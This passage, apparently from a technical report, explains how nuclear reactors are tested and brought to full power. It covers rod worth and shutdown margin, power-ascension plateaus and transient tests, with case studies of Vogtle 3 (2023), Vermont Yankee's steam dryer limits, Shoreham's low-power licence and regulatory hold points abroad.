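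These measurements check the assumption that a trip inserts enough absorber to shut the reactor down. If the rods are weaker than predicted, a trip may not shut it down with the margin that the analysis requires. A fault that pulls a bank out of the core also adds more reactivity than the analysis assumes if that bank is stronger than predicted.

The safety analysis assumes that the strongest rod stays stuck out of the core during a trip. Staff use the measured bank worths to confirm by calculation that the remaining rods provide enough shutdown margin throughout the life of the core. Suppose all the rods together are worth 8 percent in reactivity and the strongest is worth 1 percent. Subtracting that rod and a tenth of the rest for uncertainty leaves 6.3 percent. The fuel and water add back perhaps 3 percent as they cool from their full-power temperatures, so the margin is 3.3 percent. If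 the measured total were 6 percent, the margin would be only 1.5 percent.

A plant with too little margin can still be safe to run under tighter limits. Operators could keep the rods further out of the core during operation, so that more of their worth is available in a trip, or use more boron when the reactor is shut down. The inspectors' manual lists three possible responses to a result outside its acceptance criterion: changing the design, having the manufacturer evaluate the difference, or restricting how the plant operates. It also warns that results that are each within expectations can together indicate a problem.

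The NRC also asks staff to check how neutrons are distributed across the core. The pattern can reveal swapped fuel assemblies or a control rod that has come loose from its drive, so that the drive moves up while the rod stays in the core. Some detectors are not sensitive enough to measure the pattern at such low power, so the check may have to wait until power is higher.

Many of these tests are routine later in a plant's life. The *Vogtle Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Cycle 3 Startup Test Report*, written after a refueling at one of the site's older reactors, covers rod drop times, the temperature coefficient, critical boron and bank worths. BSI's standard for such restarts, *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors*, explicitly excludes a plant's first core. Predictions for a first core depend more on the model because the plant has no earlier cycle to compare with.

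### Cooling the core without pumps

If a plant loses electrical power, the coolant pumps stop. The safety analysis assumes that natural circulation then carries decay heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water.

The driving force is proportional to the temperature difference, ΔT, between the hot and cold sides of the loop. The loop's resistance grows with the square of the flow, Q, just as in the emergency cooling lines, so ΔT is proportional to Q². The heat carried away, P, is proportional to Q × ΔT, and therefore to Q³. Eight times as much heat only doubles the flow and quadruples ΔT.

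A new core has too little decay heat for a realistic test, so operators use heat from the chain reaction instead. At an AP1000, they raise the power to about 3 percent and switch off all four coolant pumps. They then hold the power steady with the control rods until the temperature of the water leaving the core stops changing. For a reactor that makes 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, 3 percent is about 100 megawatts. The Way–Wigner formula gives roughly the same amount of decay heat 40 seconds after a trip that follows a year at full power.

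The plant passes the test if ΔT is no higher than the design prediction for that power. A higher value means less water is flowing than the designers calculated and the core would run hotter after a power failure. However, ΔT is not a very sensitive sign of a blockage, since doubling the resistance of the loop would raise it by only about 26 percent. After the test, operators shut the reactor down and let temperatures even out before restarting the pumps, because a sudden flow of cooler water could raise the reactivity of a critical core.

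The NRC lets a pressurized-water plant skip this test if staff can show that its flow data match those of a similar plant that has done it. Westinghouse requires the test only on the first AP1000, because the test's stated purpose is to provide data for the operator training simulator. One test may be enough for that, but it cannot reveal a construction fault in another plant's cooling loop. Later AP1000s have to rely on flow measurements taken with the pumps running, and before first criticality the measured flow needs to reach only 90 percent of the minimum for full power.

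The licensee has to evaluate and approve the low-power test results before power ascension begins. At some plants licensed by the older two-step route, the NRC first issued a licence limited to 5 percent power.

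## Raising power through 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent

After the licensee approves the low-power results, operators raise the power in steps. The NRC wants the major tests done at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full power. For pressurized-water reactors, it wants hold points at the first three levels at least. At 50 percent power, a boiling-water reactor's core contains more steam and is more prone to power oscillations when water flow is low than when it is high, so the hold points for these reactors are specific combinations of power and flow.

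At 25 percent power, an AP1000 makes about 850 megawatts of heat, more than 50 times what the coolant pumps supplied during hot functional testing. The fuel is now much hotter than the water around it, and a lot of steam flows to the turbine. If staff could not check earlier how pipes and equipment move as they heat up, the NRC wants them to start checking at about 5 percent power.

### What staff do at a plateau

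After a pressurized-water reactor reaches 50 percent power, operators have to hold it steady for a day or two before taking many of the measurements. One reason is xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Its concentration takes that long to settle after a change in power, and until then, the changing concentration alters both the reactivity and the distribution of power in the core.

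The NRC lists eleven operations for a plateau, beginning with the tests scheduled for that power level. One of these measures the power coefficient, the change in reactivity for each percent of power. Operators change the power slightly, and staff work out how much reactivity the rods had to add or remove. If the coefficient is −0.012 percent, going from 50 to 75 percent power lowers reactivity by 0.3 percent, which operators must offset by withdrawing rods or diluting boron. In another test, at 50 percent power, operators fully insert a single strong rod and compare the lopsided power distribution with the calculated one. Staff also check that the detectors would reveal a rod out of line with its bank.

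Staff next check the neutron distribution. Seen from above, a symmetric core should produce the same power in each quarter. If one quarter produces noticeably more, a fuel assembly or control rod may be out of place. Staff also compare the distribution from top to bottom with the predicted values.

**Heat balance.** Staff then measure how much heat the reactor really produces. They calculate it from the water that enters the steam generators and the steam that leaves:

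P = m × (h_steam − h_water)

Here m is the mass of water entering per second, and h is the energy content of each kilogram. If 850 kilograms enter every second and each kilogram absorbs 2 megajoules, the steam generators receive 1,700 megawatts. The coolant pumps supply about 15 megawatts of this, so the reactor produces 1,685 megawatts, or 49.6 percent of 3,400 megawatts.

If the neutron detectors show 47 percent when the reactor is at 50 percent power, staff adjust them to match. The detectors stand outside the reactor vessel and count only the neutrons that escape, which depends on water temperature and rod positions as well as power. The high-flux trip uses the same detectors, so if they read low, the reactor trips late. Staff also check that the ranges of the intermediate-power and high-power detectors overlap, so that operators never pass through a power level that neither covers well.

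Several of the remaining checks are for problems outside the core. Staff survey the plant's equipment for readings outside the expected range. They look for unexpected radioactivity in the plant's systems and in the water and gas it releases, which could mean that fuel rods are leaking. They measure leakage from the reactor coolant system and check that leakage from the safety systems is within the amount assumed in the accident analysis. In a pressurized-water reactor, they also check for leaks through the steam generator tubes. The coolant is at higher pressure than the steam side, so a leak would carry radioactivity into the steam side.

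Two of the eleven operations concern flow and vibration, which can change abruptly between plateaus. Steam passing the mouth of a closed side pipe can make the pipe resonate, like a bottle blown across the top. A side pipe of length L resonates at a frequency of about c/(4L), where c is the speed of sound in steam, roughly 490 meters per second. Eddies form at the mouth at a frequency of about 0.4 × U/d, where U is the steam's speed and d is the side pipe's width. The resonance is strong when the two frequencies match.

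Steam flowing past the opening of a side pipe forms vortices, and the pipe resonates when they form at its natural acoustic frequency. For a side pipe one meter long and 15 centimeters wide, this happens at about 122 cycles per second, when the steam moves at 46 meters per second. If the steam moves at 50 meters per second at full power, the resonance appears at about 92 percent power. Staff could therefore find nothing wrong at 75 percent, and the resonance could still damage a valve as they raise power to 100 percent.

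In boiling-water reactors, pressure waves can crack the steam dryer, a large steel structure that removes droplets from the steam. The NRC therefore wants procedures that require operators to reduce power if data show a part might reach its structural limit. The licensee must then show the part is strong enough before raising power again.

When the tests are complete, staff review the results and estimate how close the fuel will come to its limits at the next step. They also consider whether the plant has been stable and whether radiation doses and releases are acceptable. Managers designated by the licensee must approve the increase. Staff raise the high-flux trip setting only just before the increase begins, so the lower setting protects the reactor throughout the plateau.

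### A decision at 50 percent

That estimate includes the peak linear heat rate, which is the heat produced per foot of fuel rod at the hottest point in the core. Too high a rate can overheat the fuel pellets and leaves the fuel hotter at the start of an accident. An AP1000 has about 41,000 fuel rods, each with 14 feet of fuel, which produce an average of a little under 6 kilowatts per foot (kW/ft) at full power.

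Suppose that staff measure a peak of 6.5 kW/ft at 50 percent power and that the limit is 12. If the distribution of power in the core keeps its shape, the peak rises in proportion to the power, P, in percent:

q = 6.5 × P/50

The next plateau is 75 percent. Under the NRC's guide, the trip setting may be "no greater than 20 percent beyond" the power of the next level, unless the plant's own operating limits are stricter. That could mean adding 20 percentage points to 75, for a setting of 95 percent power, or adding 20 percent of 75, for a setting of 90 percent.

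| Power | Extrapolated peak (kW/ft) | Compared with the limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent, the next plateau | 9.75 | Well below |
| 90 percent, one reading of the trip rule | 11.70 | Just below |
| 92.3 percent | 12.00 | At the limit |
| 95 percent, the other reading | 12.35 | Above |

A plant at 50 percent power has to wait there if the licensee sets the trip at 95 percent, but it can proceed if the licensee sets the trip at 90 percent. The two readings allow the same trip setting, 120 percent, only when the next level is 100 percent. For the step from 25 to 50 percent, one reading allows 70 percent and the other allows 60 percent.

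The rule sets only a maximum, so a licensee that prefers the first reading may still choose 90 percent. That puts the trip closer to the operating power, so a test that makes the power overshoot is more likely to shut the reactor down needlessly. A setting of 90 percent also leaves very little margin. If the detectors read 3 percent too low, the trip comes at a true power of almost 93 percent, where the peak is about 12.06. Under both readings, a careful reviewer would allow for that error by keeping the plant at 50 percent or setting the trip below 90 percent.

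Extrapolating only to 75 percent would have missed the problem. The plant is supposed to stop at 75, but the high-flux trip acts only when power reaches its setting. With the trip set at 95 percent, a control fault that slowly withdrew some rods could leave the reactor at 94. Other trips might stop the rise earlier, but the licensee has little experience with them on this plant at this power. It therefore has to know that the fuel would be within its limits at every power up to the high-flux trip setting.

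Permission to go to 75 percent would not determine whether the reactor could run at full power. If the peak kept rising in proportion to power, it would reach 13 kW/ft at 100 percent, which is over the limit. The power distribution usually flattens as power rises, because hotter fuel and xenon both slow the reaction most where it is strongest. Staff would find out at 75 percent whether it flattens enough. For a final trip setting of 109 percent, which is common in Westinghouse plants, the peak at 75 percent could be no higher than about 8.3 kW/ft. If it were higher, staff could try to flatten the distribution by moving rods, or accept a lower maximum power.

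The NRC also asks for the same extrapolation of the minimum departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR). Small bubbles on a fuel rod carry heat away well, but above a critical heat flow they merge into a film of steam, and the rod's temperature jumps. The DNBR is that critical heat flow divided by the actual heat flow, so it must stay above 1 by a margin.

Engineers cannot safely use simple proportion to predict the ratio of critical to actual heat flow at higher power. A ratio of 4.0 at 50 percent power would fall to 2.1 at 95 percent if only the actual heat flow changed. But the water is also hotter at higher power, which lowers the critical heat flow, so the true ratio would be below 2.1. Engineers need a model of the core to calculate how far below.

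### The order of the transient tests

At the plateaus, staff also run transient tests, in which they disturb the plant on purpose. They might stop the turbine or cut off its electrical load, then compare the plant's response with predictions. The NRC lists approximate power levels for these tests, and wants any test without one done at the lowest practical power.

| Test | Power | What it shows |
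|---|---|---|
| Loss of the turbine generator and all outside power together | 10 to 20 percent | Whether the plant copes on its own emergency supplies |
| Shutdown from outside the control room | At least 10 percent of generator load | Whether a minimum crew can keep the reactor safe from another room |
| Operation of relief valves and steam isolation valves | 25 percent | Whether they open or close at the right pressure and speed |
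| Sudden and gradual load changes | 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent | Whether automatic controls keep the plant steady |
| Loss of feedwater heating | 50 and 90 percent | How the core responds to colder water |
| Sudden stop of coolant pumps | 100 percent | Whether cooling is sufficient as the flow slows |
| Turbine trip | 100 percent | How the plant responds when the turbine stops taking steam |
| Closure of all main steam isolation valves | 100 percent, or lower in some pressurized-water plants | How pressure rises when the steam has no way out |
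| Full load rejection | 100 percent | Whether the plant can control turbine speed and excess steam |

The loss-of-all-power test comes early because a failure during it could leave the core poorly cooled. By the Way–Wigner formula, a 3,400-megawatt reactor that trips after one day at 15 percent power produces about 3 megawatts of decay heat an hour later, compared with 37 megawatts if it trips after a year at full power. The crew therefore has far more time to restore cooling if an emergency supply fails to start. Even at low power, the test shows whether the valves, batteries and controls work together.

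A full load rejection, by contrast, reveals little at low power. In this test, the generator's breaker opens, as it might after a grid fault, and the steam keeps pushing the turbine although the generator no longer resists it. The spinning parts of a large turbine generator store about as much energy as the machine delivers in five seconds at full load, and this energy grows with the square of the speed. At full load, the speed therefore rises by about 10 percent in the first second unless valves cut off the steam. At a quarter of the load, it rises by about 2.5 percent, which even slow valves might handle. The NRC asks licensees to open the breaker in the way that produces the highest credible speed.

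Before staff reject the full load, they check the relief valves at 25 percent and watch the automatic controls handle smaller load changes at every plateau. At Vogtle 3, they also tested the rapid power reduction system beforehand. After a large loss of load, this system quickly lowers the reactor's power enough for the plant to send the unused steam straight to the condenser, where it turns back into water.

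### What staff compare the results with

For each transient test, engineers predict how the plant will respond. The NRC asks them to base these predictions on real or expected values, including the reactivity coefficients of the new core, the response times of the plant's equipment and the rate at which coolant flow slows after the pumps stop. Staff measured many of these values in earlier tests. The accident analysis in the licence application contains similar predictions but uses deliberately pessimistic inputs, which might include rods that fall slowly and valves that open late.

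Suppose the reactor coolant is at 2,250 pounds per square inch and the test is a turbine trip. The pessimistic analysis predicts a peak of 2,600, the realistic one predicts 2,350, and the measured peak is 2,450. The plant easily passes against the pessimistic prediction, but the pressure rose by 200 pounds per square inch, twice the rise in the realistic prediction. Engineers who checked only the pessimistic prediction would miss this discrepancy, which means that either their model is wrong or the plant differs from its design. The same error could matter more in an accident that nobody can test.

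The NRC also rules out tests in conditions that the licensee has not analyzed, or that fall outside the assumptions of the accident analysis. In such conditions, nobody can be confident that the trips and emergency cooling will work, so the test itself could cause an accident. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators of a reactor already in service were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the reactor's pumps. The test was planned for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, but they ran it at about 200, with most of the control rods withdrawn and some protection systems disabled, and the reactor exploded.

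The NRC encourages demanding tests within the analyzed range. For example, a licensee that intends to run the plant with some pumps or heat exchangers out of service should test it with the fewest permitted in operation. But because tests must stay within that range, transient tests can confirm only the plant's response to events that analysts have thought of. Unplanned events during power ascension can reveal others, as they did at Vogtle.

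### Vogtle 3 in 2023

Vogtle 3 was already late when it began to raise power. Bracing the vibrating pipe had delayed first criticality and moved the first supply of electricity from March to April, AP reported. By mid-February, work on other problems had pushed the expected start of commercial operation to May or June, according to S&P Global (2023).

Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) gives the main dates and lists test levels of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. The extra plateau at 90 gave staff another set of measurements before full power. Power ascension took 147 days from first criticality to commercial operation:

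| Period | Progress | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March to 1 April | First criticality to first electricity on the grid | 26 |
| 1 April to 2 May | Through 25 and 50 percent, and up to 75 | 31 |
| 2 to 23 May | Reactor trip, repairs, return to 75 percent and rise to 90 | 21 |
| 23 to 29 May | Tests at 90 percent and rise to 100 | 6 |
| 29 May to 31 July | Tests at full power, outages and two more trips | 63 |

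Problems with the electricity supply to the reactor coolant pumps caused the first two trips, both at 18 percent power. On 15 March, a protective relay on the main generator tripped, the circuits feeding two of the four pumps failed to switch to another source, and the reactor then tripped automatically, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 15, 2023*. On 10 April, the voltage supplied to the pumps fell during generator tests, coolant flow became too low, and the reactor tripped again, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 11, 2023*. In both cases, operators removed the decay heat by releasing steam through relief valves.

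By 2 May, the reactor was at 75 percent power. Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-004-00* (2023) traces that day's trip to shipping flanges, covers that protect openings during transport. Construction workers had left them in pipes that drain water from the feedwater heaters to the condenser. Bypass valves had to open and close more often to remove the water, and one failed. Water rose in the heaters, three lines of heaters shut off automatically, and operators tripped the turbine.

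The sudden stop shook loose dirt that had collected in the pipes, and the dirt clogged the strainers of all three main feedwater pumps. With no main feedwater reaching the steam generators, operators tripped the reactor, which by then was down to 14 percent power. Smaller startup pumps then supplied the steam generators. Southern Nuclear reported that all safety systems worked as expected and that the event had no safety consequences.

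The flanges had been in place since construction, through the preoperational tests and two plateaus. They became a serious problem only at high power, when the plant had much more water to drain. The bypass valves had been moving frequently, which was an early sign of the problem. The equipment survey at each plateau is meant to catch such signs, but at Vogtle a failed valve led staff to the flanges before the survey did.

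The reactor was back at 75 percent by 20 May and reached 90 percent three days later. The company's new chief executive told shareholders that about ten tests remained before full power, which could come as early as 27 May (S&P Global, 2023). The NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for May 25, 2023* lists the reactor as holding its power for testing, and it was still holding the next day. It reached 100 percent on 29 May. Georgia Power expected commercial operation in June, according to its *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output for the first time*.

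The work remaining after the plant reached full power took two months, more than 40 percent of the power ascension. Staff deliberately tripped the main generator at full power to see whether the plant would settle safely. They also tripped the reactor from the remote shutdown workstation to show that they could then keep it stable for at least 30 minutes. NRC inspectors watched both tests. The NRC's *Initial Test Program and Operational Programs Integrated Inspection Report 05200025/2023011* (2023) covers a sample of the work from April to June and identifies no violations.

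That inspection report also lists the loss-of-offsite-power tests at the 25 and 50 percent plateaus. The guide calls for testing the combined loss of the turbine and offsite power at 10 to 20 percent power, but allows plants with new design features to adjust their tests.

The reactor was shut down for maintenance by 7 June and back at 51 percent on 10 June. Two days later it entered another outage, which was still going on in early July, according to the NRC's daily list.

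On 9 July, staff carried out the full load rejection test. The plant was supposed to lower its power and keep running, but the reactor tripped at 45 percent on the way down. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* gives the immediate cause as low coolant flow, which resulted from another drop in voltage to the pumps. Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-005-00* (2023) later traced this to a false water-level reading.

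The reading came from a vessel that dries and reheats steam between two stages of the turbine. Its instrument calculates the water level from a pressure difference, and a difference of only a tenth of a bar reads as about a meter of water. After the load rejection, valves opened and closed to control the turbine's speed, as designed, and the pressure in the vessel fell, but the pressure in its drain tank did not fall with it. The instrument therefore showed a falsely high level, which triggered a turbine trip meant to protect the turbine from water. This cut the power to the coolant pumps, and the reactor tripped on low flow.

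Engineers changed the software so that a false high reading after a load rejection would no longer trip the turbine. Each valve and instrument had behaved as its designers expected, but the trip logic did not account for how they affected one another. A load rejection from low power would probably have changed the pressure less and might not have exposed the fault.

The reactor was at 51 percent power and rising when the NRC compiled its list for 21 July, but it tripped again that day and was still shut down on 25 July. On 28 July, Southern Nuclear notified the NRC in *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (2023) that it had successfully completed the tests. Commercial operation began on 31 July, more than nine months after fuel loading started. The usual minimum is about three months.

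Georgia Power attributed the delays during startup to the new design of the plant's secondary side, which includes the turbine and feedwater systems, and to how staff had configured equipment there. The four trips with a reported cause fit this explanation, since all began in the turbine, generator or feedwater systems. In three of the four, the fault affected the reactor by cutting or weakening power to the coolant pumps.

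By the end of July, the plant had generated just over 800,000 megawatt-hours, equal to about 30 days at its full output of 1,100 megawatts. The core therefore held about a twelfth as much caesium-137 as it would have after a year at full power.

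## Who decides that power may rise, and on what criteria

Under the NRC's guide, the licensee's designated staff decide when a reactor may leave a plateau, and they do not need the NRC's agreement. Several other countries require the regulator's agreement before power passes certain levels, and the NRC has sometimes written similar limits into a licence.

### The licensee's committee and the NRC's inspectors

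At an AP1000, test results normally go up through the startup organization to a committee. According to the NRC's inspectors' manual, the committee usually includes the plant superintendent and the site managers of the reactor supplier and the architect-engineer, the firm that designed the rest of the plant. These members know the plant very well, but they all work for companies that want it finished. Many licensees have also promised a review by quality assurance staff or another group outside the startup organization.

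NRC inspectors read test procedures in advance, watch some of the tests and audit some of the results. The NRC says that its examination of a procedure "does not constitute approval", and the licensee may keep revising the procedure while inspectors have it.

For each AP1000, inspectors must choose at least four startup tests from a main list. They read each test's procedure, witness the test and independently analyze the technical results. The NRC budgets about 80 hours per test and 320 to 480 hours per reactor, which is at most twelve weeks' work for one person. If an inspector is late, the test goes ahead, because inspectors may not ask a licensee to wait for them.

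Inspectors do not release hold points, but other requirements limit what the licensee can do. The test program is part of the safety analysis report, so a licensee that wants to drop or weaken a promised test must put the change through a formal review, and some changes need the NRC's approval. The licensee must also stay within the operating limits in its licence. After startup, it writes a report on the design and construction faults that the tests revealed, and it must justify accepting any equipment that did not perform as predicted. The NRC can order a plant to shut down if it sees a serious danger, but such orders are not a routine step in testing.

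### Which failures stop the ascent

Few plants meet every criterion on the first attempt, so the committee needs to know which failures must stop the power increase. General Electric, which designed most American boiling-water reactors, sorts its startup criteria into two levels, as in the design control document for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor.

Level 1 criteria protect safety and the design limits of equipment. If the plant fails one, staff must put it in a condition that earlier tests have shown to be safe and keep it there until they solve the problem. They may run other tests that suit that condition, but they must repeat and pass the failed test before they move on.

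Level 2 criteria describe how well a system is expected to perform. If the plant fails one, engineers check the measurement and the prediction, then adjust the equipment or explain in writing why they accept the result. The test plan does not necessarily change.

Tests of automatic controls show how the two levels work together. Staff change a setting slightly, such as the target for the water level in the reactor, and watch the level swing before it settles. The decay ratio is the size of one swing divided by the size of the previous swing in the same direction. The Level 1 criterion is a ratio below 1, because the swings grow above that. The Level 2 criterion is a ratio of no more than 0.25.

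Suppose the water level overshoots its target by 10 centimeters, then 4, then 1.6. The ratio of each overshoot to the previous one is 0.4, so the control system passes Level 1 but fails Level 2, and staff can continue while engineers retune it. If the overshoots were 10, 11 and 12.1 centimeters, the ratio would be 1.1, and the power increase would have to stop.

Grading spares the committee from arguing over every small miss under time pressure, because the designers decided months or years earlier which ones matter. It also gives the designers a lot of influence, because if they put an important limit in Level 2, the committee can go ahead after a failure without breaking any rule. The NRC can object when it reviews the test descriptions in the licence application, but nobody has data from the plant at that stage.

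### The steam dryer limits at Vermont Yankee

Vermont Yankee was a boiling-water reactor that had run since 1972. On 2 March 2006, the NRC approved a power uprate, which allowed the reactor's owner, Entergy, to raise its maximum power from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts of heat, or 120 percent of the original limit. No one had run the reactor at these levels before, so Entergy raised the power in steps with hold points.

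The main concern was the steam dryer. After a similar uprate, vibration had badly damaged the original dryers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. Vermont Yankee had no sensors on its dryer, so Entergy attached strain gauges to the four main steam lines. An acoustic model converted the gauge readings into pressure loads on the dryer, and a structural model calculated the resulting stress in the metal.

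The stress in the dryer had to stay below the steel's fatigue limit of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi), under which the steel should survive a very large number of vibrations. At 143 cycles per second, one of the frequencies that later caused problems, the dryer vibrates more than 12 million times a day, so a part stressed well above the limit could crack quickly.

From this limit, Entergy's engineers worked backwards to a curve, L(f), the highest strain reading allowed at each frequency f. This was the Level 1 limit, and Level 2 was 80 percent of it. If S(f) is the measured reading, the stop rule was:

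- S(f) < 0.8 × L(f) at every frequency in all four steam lines: power may keep rising.
- S(f) ≥ 0.8 × L(f) at any frequency in any line: stop the rise until an engineering evaluation justifies going on.
- S(f) ≥ L(f) at any frequency in any line: reduce power until the readings are back under the curve.

These levels were stricter than General Electric's usual ones. A Level 2 failure normally calls only for an investigation, but at Vermont Yankee it stopped the power increase, and a Level 1 failure meant reducing power again.

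Entergy had proposed the monitoring plan itself. The NRC then made much of it binding through the amended licence, which Ennis (2006), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*, sent to the company. Entergy had to:

- check the strain gauges every hour
- hold the plant for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent, inspect it and send the NRC an evaluation of the dryer
- wait at each of these levels until 96 hours after the NRC's project manager confirmed receiving the evaluation
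- get the NRC's approval before relaxing the Level 1 criteria or the method behind them
- resolve the remaining uncertainties in the dryer analysis within 90 days, or return to the original maximum power.

The 96-hour wait gave the NRC time to object, but the condition did not require the NRC's consent. According to the NRC, Entergy had separately made a formal commitment not to go above a hold point if the staff's review found a safety concern. Such a commitment is weaker than a licence condition, so the arrangement fell between a licensee's hold point and a regulatory one.

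Entergy's procedure limited the rise to 16 megawatts an hour, with a four-hour pause every 40 megawatts and a 96-hour hold every 80. The rise would have taken about two weeks if nothing had gone wrong. It began on 4 March and stopped the next day at 105 percent power, when readings from one steam line reached the Level 2 curve. It stopped again on 6 April at 112.5 percent, when readings from the same line reached the curve at 143 cycles per second.

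| | First halt | Second halt |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 105 percent | 112.5 percent |
| Level 2 reached | 5 March | 6 April |
| Entergy submits its evaluation | 26 March | 20 April |
| NRC staff state that they do not object | 31 March | 21 April |
| Calculated stress at the weakest point of the dryer | 2,920 psi | 3,287 psi |
| Stress there if all four lines reached the new Level 1 curve | 9,866 psi | 9,514 psi |

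The calculated stress was less than a quarter of the fatigue limit both times. (The figures in the table add the results of two separate models.) The plant could reach Level 2 at such a low stress because the curve limited each frequency separately. A single narrow peak in one steam line was enough to stop the ascent, although it added very little to the total stress.

Entergy resolved both halts by recalculating the curve. Manoly (2006), in *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power*, gives the NRC's reasons for accepting the first change. Entergy had improved its acoustic model and the equipment that recorded the strain, which reduced the uncertainty, so a higher reading now corresponded to the same stress. NRC staff and consultants from Argonne National Laboratory reviewed the calculation and compared the new curve with measurements from Quad Cities.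 The curve was well below those measurements at high frequencies but above them at some low frequencies, which the staff planned to make sure Entergy watched closely. Manoly says the 9,866 psi in the table is about 40 percent below the fatigue limit, but it is 27 percent below.

Manoly explains in a later memorandum that the second change raised Entergy's allowance for one of the model's errors from 15 to 25 percent, which generally lowered the curve, but also allowed higher peaks at the frequencies where the plant was resonating. The NRC accepted power up to 115 percent on 21 April and up to 120 percent on 25 April.

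Entergy twice reached its pipe-strain limit and moved it, but the fatigue limit stayed at 13,600 psi. Only the conversion from pipe strain to dryer stress changed, and the licence required Entergy to re-establish the limit curve from new data if readings challenged it. A critic could still object with some force to the changes, because people who want to proceed are likely to look harder for reasons to raise a limit than to lower it.

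Before the uprate, the ACRS had concluded that the monitoring would reveal a resonance in the dryer before any part failed. Full examinations of the dryer in 2007, 2008 and 2010 showed no crack growth, according to a later summary of the plant's inspections. The rule stopped the plant when it was supposed to, but the stress was so low that the case is little evidence of how the rule would have worked with a dryer close to failure.

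### Low-power licences and Shoreham

A licence limited to 5 percent power is the oldest American form of regulatory hold point. Under the NRC's emergency planning rules, an applicant can get one before the agency has judged whether local authorities are ready for an accident. The NRC argued that a reactor held to 5 percent power contains far fewer fission products and gives operators much more time to respond.

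The Shoreham reactor, on Long Island in New York, never got past low-power testing. The Long Island Lighting Company had almost finished the plant in 1983 when Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York State supported the county. The NRC still let the company load fuel and reach criticality at a tiny fraction of full power. The company did so in February 1985, and that July the NRC issued a licence for up to 5 percent of full power.

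The company completed its low-power tests that year, but the dispute over evacuation continued until 1989. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, after the company had agreed with the state to close the plant. Shoreham never ran above 5 percent of full power. In total, it produced about as much heat as it would have in two days at full power.

The reactor's test results played little part in this outcome. The 5 percent limit let the company do useful work while the authorities took time to resolve a question about roads and local government that could not be settled by startup tests. However, the low-power tests made the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive, and dismantling it cost about 180 million dollars. The county and state had opposed the tests partly for this reason, because a plant that might never get permission to run is cheaper to abandon if it has never been critical.

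Combined licences have largely removed the low-power licensing stage. At Vogtle 3, the NRC settled emergency planning and its other major questions before fuel loading, and it issued no separate licence for operation at up to 5 percent power.

### Where the regulator must agree

Canada, Finland and France have all used regulatory hold points during power ascension.

| Reactor | Steps the regulator must release | Main evidence | Who decides |
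|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | Fuel loading | Completed ITAAC | NRC |
| Shoreham, United States | Fuel loading, going above 5 percent | Construction and test results, plus emergency planning for full power | NRC |
| Refurbished reactors, Canada | Fuel loading, leaving the guaranteed shutdown state, going above 1 and 35 percent | Licensee's declaration that the required work and tests are complete, checked by staff | Senior official acting for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission |
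| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Fuel loading, first criticality, going above about 5, 30 and 60 percent | Results of the previous stage and the regulator's own inspections | STUK, the Finnish regulator |
| Flamanville 3, France | Fuel loading, first criticality, going above 25 and 80 percent | Test results, unresolved faults, the company's internal review | The regulator's board for fuel loading, its management for 80 percent |

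The Canadian hold points apply to old reactors, such as those at Darlington and Bruce in Ontario, that return to service after the licensee has replaced major parts of the core. In the guaranteed shutdown state, operators make criticality impossible, for example by adding a strong neutron absorber to the heavy water around the fuel channels. Leaving this state allows a chain reaction. Above 35 percent power, the licensee manages the rest of the ascent without needing further release.

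STUK approved the startup of Olkiluoto 3, a large pressurized-water reactor of the French-German EPR design, in smaller steps. The reactor became critical in December 2021 and began regular production in April 2023. Equipment faults contributed more to this delay than waiting for permits did.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's current commissioning guide, SSG-28 (2014), gives the operating organization the main responsibility for the test program. It recommends reviews and hold points between stages, with the regulator's approval where national rules require it. The agency does not prescribe power levels for these hold points.

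The French rules for Flamanville 3, also an EPR, are unusually detailed. *Décision no 2024-DC-0780 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 7 mai 2024* (2024) permits fuel loading and sets the conditions for each later step. The five board members of ASN, the French nuclear regulator, signed the decision. ASN became ASNR in 2025 when it merged with the state's nuclear safety research institute.

EDF, the owner, had to apply for first criticality at least four working days ahead. The application had to give the results of the tests so far and list the remaining tests, every temporary device in the plant, and every unresolved fault in important equipment, with a reason each fault could wait and a deadline for fixing it. EDF also had to send its internal commission's report on the test results. ASN agreed in September 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR approved for start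 up* compares this agreement to the one French reactors need before restarting after each maintenance outage.

An agreement can also lapse. If a new problem appears before first criticality and the regulator considers the repair significant, EDF has to apply again. The same applies if EDF shuts the reactor down after criticality to make a significant repair.

To go above 25 percent power, EDF had to supply the physics test results and show that the system that monitors and protects the core was working and had conservative settings. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) reports that EDF applied on 21 January 2025 and added information on 29 January. The regulator agreed on 31 January.

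To get approval to go above 80 percent, EDF had to submit a first version of its file after the tests at 60 percent and update it after those at 80. It applied on 2 December 2025, revised the application on 8 December and completed it on 11 December. The next day, the deputy director general signed ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625 du président de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025) on behalf of the agency's president. The decision grants approval on the grounds that EDF's evidence was satisfactory and that ASNR's spot checks between 25 and 80 percent had found nothing that cast doubt on the reactor's fitness. The plant reached full power within days, as World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* reported.

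Flamanville's startup formally continued after the reactor reached full power. The first complete inspection was due within 30 months of fuel loading, or by early November 2026. Yaktu's *L’EPR de Flamanville s’arrête pour 350 jours d’inspection* (2026) reported in September that EDF planned to stop the plant for 350 days, carry out about 20,000 tasks and replace the reactor vessel's lid, which has known defects. EDF must send the regulator its final startup file no later than six months after the restart. If the shutdown began by the deadline and keeps to plan, the file will be due by spring 2028.

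### Expertise, schedule pressure and independence

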